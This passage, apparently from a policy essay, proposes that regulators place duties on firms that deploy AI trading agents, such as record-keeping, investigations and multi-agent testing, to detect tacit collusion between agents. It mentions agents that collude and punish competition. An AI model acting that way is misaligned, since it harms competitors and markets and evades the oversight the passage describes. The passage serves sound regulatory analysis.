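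Regulators could instead impose duties on the firms that deploy agents, without deciding whether two learning algorithms can agree. They could require each firm to keep records of its agents' rationales and versions, investigate when a broker or exchange reports a joint pattern, and test whether its agents punish competition. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them. Testing one firm's agent alone would miss behaviour that appears only when it trades alongside a rival's agent, so an exchange or regulator would have to run some tests with several firms' agents in the same simulated market. Such duties seem easier to justify than penalties for high profits alone, because almost all the evidence of tacit collusion by AI traders still comes from simulations.
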